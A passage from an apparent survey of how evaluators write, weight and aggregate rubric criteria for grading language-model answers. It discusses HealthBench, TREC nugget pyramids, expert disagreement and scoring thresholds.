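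Anyone who doubts a GAPS criterion can look up its source. Chen, Sun and colleagues criticise HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted points without giving a transparent reason. But a guideline can't support a list for a question it doesn't settle, such as how to manage several small lung nodules during the second trimester of pregnancy. GAPS has seven questions of this kind, and for these the agent has to extrapolate from related evidence to decide what an answer must contain. GPT-5 averaged 0.72 on factual questions but 0.45 on these seven, where the other models scored below 0.35. The team attributes the drop to weak reasoning under uncertainty, but some answers may have lost marks for sensible extrapolations that differed from the agent's.

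GAPS also applies a small penalty to passages that match none of the positive criteria. This discourages padding, but an answer may lose marks for a useful remark that isn't on the list, instead of just earning none for it as it would under other rubrics.

Five senior clinicians agreed with the automated grading in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77. This is evidence that the software can determine whether an answer meets the criteria, but not that clinicians would have chosen the same criteria. Patients have no role at any step.

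Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines set general professional standards and were never meant to serve as a standard of truth. Committees update them infrequently, and they have to be simple enough for people to follow, so they are poorly suited to unusual cases. In one published case, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure was taking diltiazem, which had made her legs swell. The furosemide she took for the swelling had worsened her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. When Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that cites guidelines, it recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. OpenEvidence's plan would probably have scored higher than the physician's on a list of points based on the same guidelines.

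Treating an official document as complete can even lead to false claims about what it omits. In another published case, ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, cured a patient's recurrent pancreatitis, a use the drug's US label doesn't cover. Kaul and Khurshid gave Google's model Gemini the label and asked it to check a multiple-choice question about the case. Gemini confirmed the wrong answer, that the drug would be ineffective. When they added the case report, it chose the right answer, so it could reason about the case well enough but needed information the label lacked.

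### Checking physicians' criteria against guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid also checked how far the clinicians' criteria in HealthBench Professional match official guidance. For each of the 1,135 criteria, they used Gemini 3 Flash to search for a supporting passage in a guideline or similar document.

| Result | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 | 77.6% |
| The criterion is not clinical (formatting, asking for context) | 150 | 13.2% |
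| The guideline has nothing on the matter | 67 | 5.9% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.5% |
| The guideline notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.8% |

Of the clinical criteria, 89% had support. Kaul and Khurshid inspected the results, allowed for an error rate of up to 3%, and reported a cautious figure of 86%.

They contrast this with large studies in which only 55% to 60% of actual care followed guidelines. They suggest that clinicians who write criteria for an abstract grading task may fall back on official documents and leave out much of what they know from practice. This is plausible, but the two figures measure different things. A criterion counts as supported if the software finds one passage that backs it. Care can depart from a guideline for many reasons, and some of them, such as a physician not knowing the guideline, are no argument for relying on practice.

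The 28 contradictions don't show which document is wrong. A physician may have remembered an old recommendation or made a mistake. The guideline may also be out of date, or describe the usual patient when the conversation concerns an unusual one. Guidelines can also differ from each other. US cholesterol guidelines from 2018 focus on LDL cholesterol, while Canadian guidelines from 2021 give equal standing to apolipoprotein B, which reflects the number of harmful particles in the blood. A criterion that made apolipoprotein B a main measure could conflict with the US guidelines and agree with the Canadian ones.

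The software may also have misread some of the documents. A 3% error rate across the 985 clinical criteria would produce about 30 errors, roughly as many as there are contradictions. To settle each case, someone would have to compare the criterion with the guideline and then look at what happened to patients who received the treatment.

A list drawn only from guidelines would have lacked 254 of these criteria, more than a fifth. Over half of the 254 are non-clinical, such as asking the user for context, and can determine whether an answer suits the person who asked. The 67 criteria that the guidelines don't address at all could be either practical knowledge that committees never wrote down or one clinician's preference.

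### A reference answer

Another approach is to turn the contents of a good answer into criteria. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *RubricHub* because models that see only the question tend to write criteria that are generic or have little to do with real answers. Their software shows a model a reference answer while the model writes the list. A list from a single model might still require answers to follow that model's own approach, so several models write lists and the software merges them.

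The software then looks at two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles unusual inputs within a set running time. The final collection covers about 110,000 questions, and the medical and writing questions average more than 30 criteria each.

Li and colleagues want these harder criteria for training, where they are useful because they leave a strong model room to improve. They are less suitable for measuring completeness, because the software adds points found in excellent answers, whether or not the asker needed them. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages about 0.6 on the lists. That could mean it leaves out 40% of what people need, or that the lists include many points people don't need.

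If evaluators record where each criterion came from, others can at least question it. *Rubricon* (2026) requires every criterion to have a short justification and, where possible, to cite the reference answer, source material or policy behind it. It also defines a "major" criterion as one needed for a response to be complete, so the writer has to decide which points a complete response needs.

### A language model

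A model can also write the list without any document. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to produce criteria that together capture "everything a physician would care about" for a given response. The resulting list is the model's prediction of what a physician would want.

Dhole and Agichtein compared such predictions with lists that people had written for HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. Their measures included the share of human criteria that no model criterion resembled closely enough and the share of model criteria that resembled no human one. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, matched the human lists poorly without examples, but did much better when given human-written lists for similar questions. Dhole and Agichtein call the model's unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be good points that the human writer forgot.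 Similarity to a human list shows how well the model imitates it, which is evidence of quality only if the human list is good.

Models also write different lists on different occasions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. For each task, an AI agent reads the project's code and writes weighted criteria for a good solution. A second model then grades proposed code changes (patches) against these criteria.

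In principle, the correct criteria are the ones a maintainer who knows the project would set. Gerek and colleagues treat each list as a sample of those criteria, but no maintainer took part, so the agent has to estimate the full set.

They chose 100 tasks and measured two kinds of variation. First they had the judge grade 400 patches five times with the same lists. Then they had the agent write three separate lists for each task and graded patches against all of them.

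| | Same list, judged again | New list for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of scores | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Kendall's tau between rankings of a task's patches | 0.960 | 0.732 to 0.750 |

Scores varied about four times as much between lists as between repeated judgments with one list. Changing the list typically raised or lowered a patch's score by about 0.11. An evaluator who tests reliability by rerunning the judge with the same list would therefore miss most of the variation.

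The overall usefulness of the scores was more stable. Gerek and colleagues calculated the chance that a patch that passed the project's tests would outscore one that failed. It was between 0.818 and 0.842 for each of the three sets of lists. As with nuggets, errors on individual tasks largely average out, but this comparison would not reveal a requirement that the model always omits.

Grading solutions already known to be good can reveal the opposite fault, needless requirements. The projects' own patches averaged 0.814 on the lists written for their tasks. Only 59 of the 500 met every criterion, and 47 scored below half. Some of these patches may have real shortcomings, and the judge may have made mistakes, but a list is worth rechecking when an accepted solution scores below half on it.

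### Keeping the points that separate products

Models can write far more criteria than anyone would use, so evaluators need a way to choose among them. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, took 104 questions from users of a financial research service, such as which of two medical companies was the better investment. They collected reports on each question from ten AI products, and language models turned the contents of the reports into 14,450 candidate criteria. The team then applied two filters:

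1. Three judge models graded all ten reports on each criterion. The criterion survived only if the three agreed on every report, which left 3,687.
2. A surviving criterion also had to separate the products, so that at least one report met it and at least one did not. This left 2,600.

Of the 1,087 criteria that the second filter removed, all ten reports met 1,056 and none met the other 31.

| Product | Share met of 3,687 criteria | Share met of 2,600 criteria |
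|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 69.95% | 58.58% |
| ChatGPT | 61.57% | 46.69% |
| Perplexity | 44.32% | 22.23% |

Luan and colleagues report that the second filter left the ranking unchanged. The filter could hardly have changed it, because every product lost credit for the same 1,056 criteria. Kimi met 945 more criteria than Perplexity both before and after the filter. The gap looks wider afterwards because 945 is 26% of the longer list and 36% of the shorter one.

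The second filter did change what the score measures. Before it, the score was the share of all the agreed points that a product's reports made. Afterwards, it was the share of only the points on which the products differed. The filter removed the points that every report made, which may include the ones an investor needs most. That could be why every product included them. Perplexity's 22% excludes 1,056 points that its reports got right, so it does not show that they left out more than three quarters of what users needed.

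The new score also depends on which products are in the comparison. If the team added an eleventh product that missed many of the basics, those points would separate the products again and return to the list. The other ten products' scores would then rise without any change to their reports. This does no harm when choosing between products, but it makes the score unsuitable for measuring completeness.

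The first filter also probably favors points that are easy to check, since it removed the three quarters of candidates on which judges disagreed about at least one report. When the team had one model repeat its judgments, its verdicts changed most often on criteria about insight, in 10% of cases, compared with 7% for criteria about following instructions. Luan and colleagues call the final criteria "gold", but explain that this means reproducible and informative, and that they have not proved each one correct.

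The candidate criteria came from the ten products' reports, so a risk that appeared in none of them was unlikely to become a criterion. The first nugget lists at TREC had the same limitation. The users who supplied the questions might have noticed such gaps, but they did not help choose the criteria.

### Criteria that change as experts read answers

People who write criteria often revise them once they start reading answers. Shankar and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it criteria drift. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) cites it as one reason benchmarks made entirely by hand can be unreliable. An expert whose standards change halfway through judges the later answers by different criteria from the earlier ones.

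Revising the list during grading may improve it, since an evaluator might not think of penalising a mixture of bleach and vinegar until an answer recommends one. But it is unfair to grade some answers before a revision and others after it. Evaluators can avoid this by regrading every answer once the list is final. Regrading used to be expensive, but a model judge makes it cheap. Gerek and colleagues paid about half a cent to grade a typical patch.

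Later work has dealt with drift in different ways. Gerek and colleagues prevent it by having the agent write the list before grading begins, without seeing any of the patches. This keeps the list independent of the answers, but it also means the agent can't learn from them when writing it. Dietz instead lets experts read answers and revise their criteria while they are still writing the list.

Experts may need help writing criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes workshops in which subject experts developed criteria for a model that would judge a chatbot. The experts often confused assessing the chatbot with improving the criteria, and one had to keep remembering which task they were meant to be doing.

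### Experts who start from a model's draft

Giving experts a draft to edit saves time, as the TREC assessors found. But Dietz warns that people who see a machine's suggestion before forming their own opinion tend to accept it, even when it is wrong. Dietz calls the result of this anchoring the rubber-stamp effect. When reviewers check a list of points, missing entries are also harder to notice than bad ones, because nothing on the page prompts reviewers to think of them.

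Dietz bases the warning on earlier research into how people check AI decisions and reports no new experiment with draft lists, so it is uncertain how strongly drafts influence the choice of points. Anchoring may help explain why TREC's automatic rankings agreed better with rankings from edited drafts than with rankings from handwritten lists, although the two sets covered different questions.

Dietz's solution is to have people decide what matters and leave the wording and matching to a model. A prototype tool divides the work like this:

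1. The expert reads answers from several systems in random order, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights important passages or writes notes. On a question about avocados, the expert might note a rise in crime linked to their popularity.
2. The model rewrites the note as a question that answers can be checked against, such as how demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit it.
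3. The expert labels the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or avoid.
4. The model shows which answers would match the nugget, with quotations. If it matches too many or too few, the expert can reword it before adding it to the list.
5. The model grades all the answers, and the expert checks whether the resulting ranking of systems seems right.

The model is not allowed to propose points, so every entry on the list began with something a person noticed. This keeps the expert from being anchored by a draft list, but the expert still starts from AI-generated answers and may overlook whatever those answers all omit. Writing down a few essential points before opening the tool would give the expert some protection against this.

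In the last step, the expert can adjust the weights of the different labels after seeing the ranking. If they keep adjusting until the ranking matches their impression, the ranking is no longer independent evidence that the impression was right. They could avoid this problem by settling the list and weights on some questions and testing them on others.

Dietz has experts choose the nuggets, but the tool's method could also suit the people the answers are for. A patient who couldn't write a list of requirements from scratch might still highlight the passages that helped and note what was confusing. An expert could then add the risks the patient couldn't have known about.

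## How far experts agree on the essential points

Experts can disagree about which points belong on a list, how much each one matters, and whether a particular answer makes a point. Researchers often report a single figure for agreement, but it usually covers only agreement on whether answers make the points, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

Suppose a professional cleaner and a building surveyor each write five points for the question about black mould. They each then check Answer A, the four-sentence reply, against both lists.

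| Point | Cleaner's list | Surveyor's list | In Answer A, according to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a cleaner that kills mould | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the silicone if the stain remains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air the room and wear gloves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leave the cleaner on long enough | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never mix bleach with other cleaners | Yes | No | No |
| Check for a leak behind the tiles | No | Yes | No |
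| Keep the shower dry afterwards | No | Yes | No |
| Tell the landlord, if renting | No | Yes | No |

The two experts agree on all eight verdicts, so their kappa is 1. But their lists have only two points in common, and Answer A scores 4/5 on the cleaner's list and 2/5 on the surveyor's. If a researcher had asked both experts to grade with the cleaner's list, they would have agreed perfectly and the researcher would never have learned about the leak.

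Experts who agree on a list of points can still disagree about how important each point is. Suppose the list had only the two points that the cleaner and the surveyor shared, using the mould-killing product and replacing the silicone. If the cleaner gave three quarters of the weight to the product and the surveyor gave three quarters to the silicone, an answer that mentioned only the product would score 0.75 with the cleaner's weights and 0.25 with the surveyor's.

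### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of HealthBench's physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and a model's response and marked whether the response met one criterion. The judgments cover 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion, nearly all graded by two physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of them.

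The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who guessed "met" at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases, so the physicians' agreement corresponds to a kappa a little under 0.4.

To find out where the variation in verdicts came from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model with four parts:

verdict = overall average + physician + criterion + remainder

The expected verdict is higher when the physician is lenient or when most answers meet the criterion. The remainder is the part of the verdict that these two adjustments don't explain.

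| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally strict overall. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Some of the unexplained 81.8%, which Borgohain and Mariathas treat as noise in the physicians' judgments, is not disagreement. Their model has no term for the individual response, so when both physicians agree that one response met a criterion and another did not, that difference also ends up in the remainder. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree, or about 0.11 here. By that estimate, a little under 60% of all the variation is disagreement about particular cases, and a little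 over 20% is differences between responses that the physicians agreed on.

Very little predicted which cases experts would disagree on. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Response length made no clear difference, and a model given the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance.

The clearest pattern concerned missing information. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases.

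| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Experts disagreed 28.0% of the time where information was missing and 13.2% of the time where there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement (disagreements per agreement) were therefore 2.55 times as high where information was missing. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference to the odds.

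One explanation is that physicians fill gaps differently. If a message doesn't give the patient's age, one physician may picture a young adult and another a frail 80-year-old, and the same advice may be adequate for only one of those patients. When the medical evidence is unsettled, both physicians can agree that a response should say so. However, the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in the criteria. Conversations with gaps probably have more criteria about asking for information, and disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of cases about seeking context.

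A more basic limit is that these judgments all concern HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, which physicians had already agreed were relevant. The graders couldn't object that a point was unnecessary or propose one that was missing. The 22.5% measures how often physicians disagree about whether a response makes a point after others have decided it belongs. It provides very little evidence about whether a second physician would have chosen the same points, especially for the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations.

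### When a document supplies the points

Completeness can look much easier to judge. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, had two experts separately grade 100 answers to questions about UK public health guidance. The experts agreed better on completeness than on any other quality:

| Quality | Kappa between the two experts |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness to the guidance | 0.60 |
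| Factual consistency | 0.46 |
| Clarity | 0.35 |

With only 100 answers, the completeness figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.58 and 0.89. Even 0.58 is well above the rough figure for HealthBench.

The task explains much of the difference. A language model wrote each question from a single passage of guidance, and the experts had that passage and a reference answer. An answer was complete if it included every key point from the guidance needed to answer the question. The experts still had to decide which sentences in the passage were needed, but they didn't have to consider everything a worried member of the public might want to know. The questions also left little for the experts to fill in, because the passage was known to answer them.

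The two results are therefore compatible, since people can agree closely on completeness when a document has already narrowed down the essential points and still disagree more when they have to imagine the patient.

In one experiment, most of the agreement between language models acting as graders depended on their being given the same criteria. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that the models' scores correlated at only about 0.22 to 0.25 when each model wrote its own rubric before grading, and at about 0.59 when they used identical rubrics.

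### Experts who work independently

Researchers can measure agreement on which points are essential only if experts write their lists without seeing each other's. Few studies have done this for the questions people ask chatbots. The closest evidence comes from clinical examinations and scientific peer review.

Benchmark teams more often ask experts to approve criteria someone else wrote. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, experts agreed on the validity of the criteria 93.9% of the time. Such checks help catch bad criteria, but approving a point is much easier than thinking of it. The cleaner would probably have approved the surveyor's point about leaks, and a validity check would have shown agreement between them even though their own lists were mostly different.

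Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026), in *WHBench*, came close to providing the missing test. For each of 47 questions about women's health, four to six clinicians wrote reference answers without seeing one another's. The answers averaged 94 words, short enough that the clinicians had to choose what to include. Maurya and colleagues do not report how far the answers overlapped. Their agreement figures compare two language models that were given the clinicians' answers and a checklist when grading answers. The models' kappa on completeness was 0.50.

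An older medical study, Nendaz's *Degree of concurrency among experts in data collection and diagnostic hypothesis generation*, measured how much doctors overlap in what they ask and check. Six experienced internists each examined standardised patients (people trained to act out an illness) with the same seven complaints. The study recorded each doctor's questions and checks because examiners can turn this information into checklists for grading students. It reports limited overlap between the doctors, and at least three of them were needed to produce a checklist with a reliability of 0.80.

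The Spearman–Brown formula gives an idea of what this implies for a single expert. If one expert's list has reliability r, the combined lists of k experts have reliability:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If three doctors reach 0.80 but two do not, r must be between about 0.57 and 0.67. The value of r for a rubric written by one physician could easily be in that range, and most readers of the rubric's scores could not tell.

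More recent figures come from peer review, where scientists reviewing the same paper each write down the problems they think matter, usually without seeing the other reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms, then used a language model to compare criticisms from different reviewers. The model had correctly classified 92.7% of 164 hand-labelled pairs, and the team adjusted the results for the model's errors.

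On average, only 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review. The figure rises to 43.8% if any two criticisms of the same part of the paper count as a match. For example, one reviewer might say that a chart has no error bars and the other that its colours are hard to tell apart. Two experts listing essential points can likewise agree that an answer must cover treatment but disagree on what it should say. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) recommends writing nuggets as questions with answers partly for this reason, so that the question records what someone needs to know and the answers can vary.

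Kim and colleagues also report that 3.4% of all possible pairs of criticisms matched, a figure that makes the overlap look much smaller than it is. Two identical lists of eight points produce 64 pairs, of which eight match, so even perfect agreement would give 12.5%. The share of one list's points that also appear on the other is a better guide to whether a second expert would have written the same rubric.

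Other studies of peer review have found similarly low overlap between reviewers. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) reports 28.6% for *Nature* journals and 35.3% for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after adjusting for the number of comments. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that one person's review contains 27% of the other reviewers' combined concerns at ICLR and 14% at *Nature Communications*.

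These percentages probably exaggerate how much experts would disagree about a rubric. Editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise, and reviewers look for faults rather than list everything a good paper should contain. A reviewer who leaves out a criticism may have missed it or thought it too minor to mention. Overlap may also be higher for the points that matter most. In the same 2026 comparison, a GPT model's reviews contained 46% of the human reviewers' essential concerns but only 12% of their minor ones. If the overlap between two human reviewers follows the same pattern, experts should agree more on a short list of essentials than on a list of 30 criteria.

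Comparing lists by their wording can also miss points that overlap in practice. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* tests the overlap between expert and model-written rubrics more directly. It changes an answer so that it newly meets or fails one criterion, then checks whether this also changes which criteria it meets on the other list. When answers newly met a model's criterion, their results on the expert's list stayed the same in 82% to 87% of cases, so the improvement earned no credit there. Researchers could run the same test on lists by two experts.

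### How much each point matters

There is even less evidence about importance. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the views of a five-member panel that labelled each criterion essential or not. They summarised the votes with a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, the content validity ratio:

(votes for essential − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

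A criterion is rated 1 if everyone on the panel calls it essential and −1 if nobody does; four votes out of five give 0.6. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria with more weight tended to be the ones the panel considered less essential, so an answer could miss what the panel cared about most and still score well.

The panel, however, was simulated by a language model, which generated a set of expert profiles for each task, such as a heart specialist and a compliance officer, and simulated their votes. The result shows that the experts' weights sometimes conflict with a model's estimate of what experts consider essential, and either could be wrong.

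Research on medical records offers a design for testing real experts. In *Is the problem list in the eye of the beholder?*, Krauss, Boonstra and colleagues (2016) gave 32 primary care physicians the same three complex cases, each two to four pages long. The physicians listed each patient's problems, ranked them and explained how they chose the order. A similar study of rubrics could measure separately how much experts disagree about which points to include and how important each point is. Their explanations would help show whether they had different priorities or had just overlooked something.

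### Disagreement as noise

If experts all have roughly the same ideal list in mind and each forgets some of it, their disagreement is noise. Combining several lists should then bring the result closer to the ideal, as it did for the internists' checklists. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement is noise.

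Some evidence also suggests that combining lists improves them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compares medical criteria retained by consensus among several language models with criteria from a single model. Two medical experts rated 136 criteria of each kind without knowing which were which, and both found the consensus criteria more clinically relevant. However, relevance ratings don't show whether a list leaves out important points, and consensus may remove useful points that only one model proposed.

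The share of essential points that a combined list contains depends heavily on how experts combine their lists. The table shows this share, assuming each expert independently has a 26% chance of listing any given essential point, which would produce about the overlap that Kim and colleagues found.

| Method | Calculation | Essential points on the list |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.26 | 26% |
| Three experts, keep every point | 1 − 0.74³ | 59% |
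| Three experts, keep points listed by at least two | 3 × 0.26² × 0.74 + 0.26³ | 17% |
| Eight experts, keep every point | 1 − 0.74⁸ | 91% |

A majority rule would make the list worse than a single expert's, because it discards any point that most experts forgot. Majority votes work better if the experts pool their points and then vote on each one, because an expert can then support a good point they hadn't thought of.

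The calculation assumes that every point is equally easy to think of and that experts miss points independently of one another. Language models in particular tend to miss the same points. In Kim and colleagues' study, one AI reviewer covered 26.9% of a human reviewer's criticisms. If AI reviewers missed points independently, three would have covered about 61%, but they covered 46.3%. Pooling lists from similar models therefore adds less than the calculation predicts.

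The best argument against treating disagreement as noise is that greater consensus doesn't necessarily bring a list closer to what anyone needs. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to clarify rubrics by finding the criteria on which model judges disagreed, without using human labels. The clarified rubrics made the judges agree more with each other but not with people. Combining experts' lists carries a similar risk if the experts have good reasons to differ. For example, a panel of mostly homeowners might vote to remove the point about telling the landlord, although a tenant may need it more than any other.

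### Disagreement as information

On the other reading, experts disagree because there is more than one legitimate standard of completeness. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* gives the example of a patient with a family history of breast cancer. One clinician may put it on the problem list because it prompts more frequent testing. Another may leave it off because the record already has a section for family history and a longer list is harder to use. Both clinicians noticed the family history and can explain their choice, so asking more clinicians would only show which policy is more popular.

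HealthBench offers some support for this reading. Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, and found that these differences accounted for about half of the variation they had first attributed to the criterion, or roughly 8% of the total. Physicians who are about equally strict overall may therefore still differ consistently in how strictly they apply particular criteria.

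Points that experts leave out are also often sound. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, yet scientists in the relevant field judged 81.8% of these correct. The blog post *peer review agreement* argues that differences between reviewers are a strength, and that there would be little reason to invite several if everyone expected them to agree.

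But averaging out errors is also a good reason to invite several reviewers. A point can also be correct without being essential. The scientists rated 57.6% of the correct criticisms that no human had made as highly significant, compared with 63.5% of those that a human had also made. The strongest objection is that an expert can call any omission a difference in standards. If an answer suggests adding vinegar to bleach and an expert's rubric has no penalty for it, the expert has made a mistake, whoever the answer is for.

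Both readings are probably right about some points, and experts could help sort out which are which:

1. The evaluator describes the asker and what that person wants to do, since some disagreement may come only from experts imagining different people.
2. Each expert writes a list alone, and writes another for some of the same questions a few weeks later. Differences between an expert's own two lists can't reflect a stable standard.
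3. The experts exchange lists and mark each unfamiliar point as essential, optional or unnecessary, with a reason.

If an expert left a point off their list but agrees it is essential when shown it, the omission was an oversight and the point belongs on the combined list. If experts still disagree because they have different readers or purposes in mind, the evaluator can keep separate lists and report a score for each. Answer A would then score 0.80 for a reader who wants to clean the mould safely and 0.40 for one who wants to stop it coming back, whereas its average of 0.60 would not be accurate for either reader.

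## Weighting the points and adding them up

Even when experts agree on a list of key points, someone has to decide how much each one is worth and how to turn the verdicts into a score. The simplest way to mark importance is a two-way label, such as TREC's vital and okay. HealthBench's physicians gave each criterion a number of points. Some evaluators sort key points into a few named tiers and convert the names to numbers later. Others ask several people which key points are vital and count the votes.

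Converting labels to numbers can have unexpected results. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall, and Gunjal and colleagues set the values of these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. One important point and one optional point together therefore earn as much as one essential point.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried scoring without numerical weights. The judge read the whole list with its labels and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Models trained on these ratings did better overall than models trained on the weighted sum, but nobody can see how the judge traded one point off against another.

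### The trouble with one assessor's labels

In TREC's early scoring, as in the strict vital recall of its recent tracks, only vital nuggets earned credit. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, examined how much this made scores depend on one assessor's labels. For a 2005 question about the F-16 fighter plane, the only nugget the assessor marked as vital was that the first F-16s were built in 1974. An answer could describe the aircraft at length and still score zero if it left out that date.

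The median score across entries was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. Short lists of vital nuggets can explain only part of this, because just 13, 17 and 21 questions in those years had one or two vital nuggets, and many of the systems were also poor.

To find out how much the labels mattered, Lin and Demner-Fushman had nine other people label the same nuggets. The rankings of systems changed only moderately, with an average Kendall's tau between 0.88 and 0.92 depending on the year. The number of questions with a median score of zero changed much more, ranging from 29 to 49 for 2004 depending on whose labels they used.

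### Nugget pyramids

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau had already proposed a way to combine several people's views of importance in 2004, for grading summaries. Their pyramid method starts from a set of model summaries written by different people. Annotators mark the facts in them, called content units, and weight each unit by the number of model summaries that contain it. Units that appear in nearly all of them form the top of the pyramid, and a good summary should include those before any from lower down.

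Lin and Demner-Fushman adapted the method to nuggets, but with a shortcut. They kept the first assessor's list and asked the others only to label each nugget vital or okay:

- weight of a nugget = number of people who call it vital ÷ highest such number for any nugget on the list
- recall = total weight of the nuggets in the answer ÷ total weight of all the nuggets

The length allowance stayed the same. The shortcut saves a lot of work, but nobody can vote for a nugget that the first assessor didn't think of.

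NIST tried the method in 2006. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) prints the votes for a question that asked for interesting facts about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. Eight people produced nine sets of labels, because the assessor who wrote the list labelled it twice.

| Nugget | Vital votes | Weight | Author's first label | Author's second label |
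|---|---|---|---|---|
| They married in St George's Chapel, Windsor | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 | Vital | Vital |
| The Queen gave them the Wessex title | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Okay | Okay |
| They had a long courtship | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | Vital | Okay |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | Okay | Okay |
| His siblings' marriages all ended in divorce | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | Okay | Okay |
| He arranged for William to look more cheerful in a photo | 0 | 0/6 = 0 | Okay | Okay |

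Suppose an answer mentions the title, the Queen's delight and the divorces. Its recall is zero under either set of the author's labels, but (0.67 + 0.50 + 0.33) ÷ 3, or 0.50, under the pyramid. The author's labels also changed over time, so an answer that mentioned only the chapel would have had a recall of 0.50 with the first set and 1 with the second.

The pyramid reduced the problems it was meant to solve. With enough assessors, the number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17 for 2003, 23 for 2004 and 27 for 2005. Rankings from the ten-person pyramid also agreed better with each individual's ranking, with an average tau of 0.93 to 0.94, although some of this improvement is automatic because the pyramid includes each person's labels. Most of the gain in agreement came from adding a second assessor. Lin and Demner-Fushman recommended about five, because additional votes kept reducing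 the number of zero-median questions until roughly that point.

In 2006, the extra labels took each assessor a couple of hours. Of the 1,711 possible pairs of systems, 617 had a statistically significant difference in pyramid scores, compared with 557 for the single assessor's scores. This helps developers, who often need to detect small improvements, but it doesn't show that the pyramid better measures what a reader needs.

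Dang and Lin raise this objection themselves, noting that pyramid weights may describe only a "mythical average user". As an alternative, they score the answer separately with each person's labels and average the scores. For the answer above, three of the nine sets of labels give a recall of 0 and three give 1. The other three give 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The average is again 0.50, although only one set of labels produces that score.

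A pyramid treats some nuggets as important in themselves, while averaging people's scores treats importance as depending on who is asking. The two methods still gave almost the same results in 2006, with a correlation of 0.985 even for answers to single questions. But neither average shows that the answer about the wedding would satisfy some readers completely and others not at all.

### Adding up, thresholds and essential points

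Wherever the weights come from, most rubrics add them up, so enough minor points can make up for a missing essential one. An answer to the mould question could earn 17 of the 25 points, or 0.68, without naming anything that kills mould.

ClinConsensus, the Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, uses a threshold to make this harder. All its criteria have equal weight. Alongside the plain share of criteria met, Zheng and colleagues report a score that gives an answer no credit until it meets ten:

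credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than ten

Suppose someone describes chest pain, and an answer meets 12 of the 30 criteria but doesn't tell the person to call an ambulance. The table shows the answer's score calculated in three ways, and what each score would be if the answer added that instruction and met a thirteenth criterion.

| Rule | Without the ambulance | With the ambulance |
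|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 12/30 = 0.40 | 13/30 = 0.43 |
| ClinConsensus threshold | 3/21 = 0.14 | 4/21 = 0.19 |
| Zero if the ambulance is missing, otherwise the share met | 0 | 0.43 |

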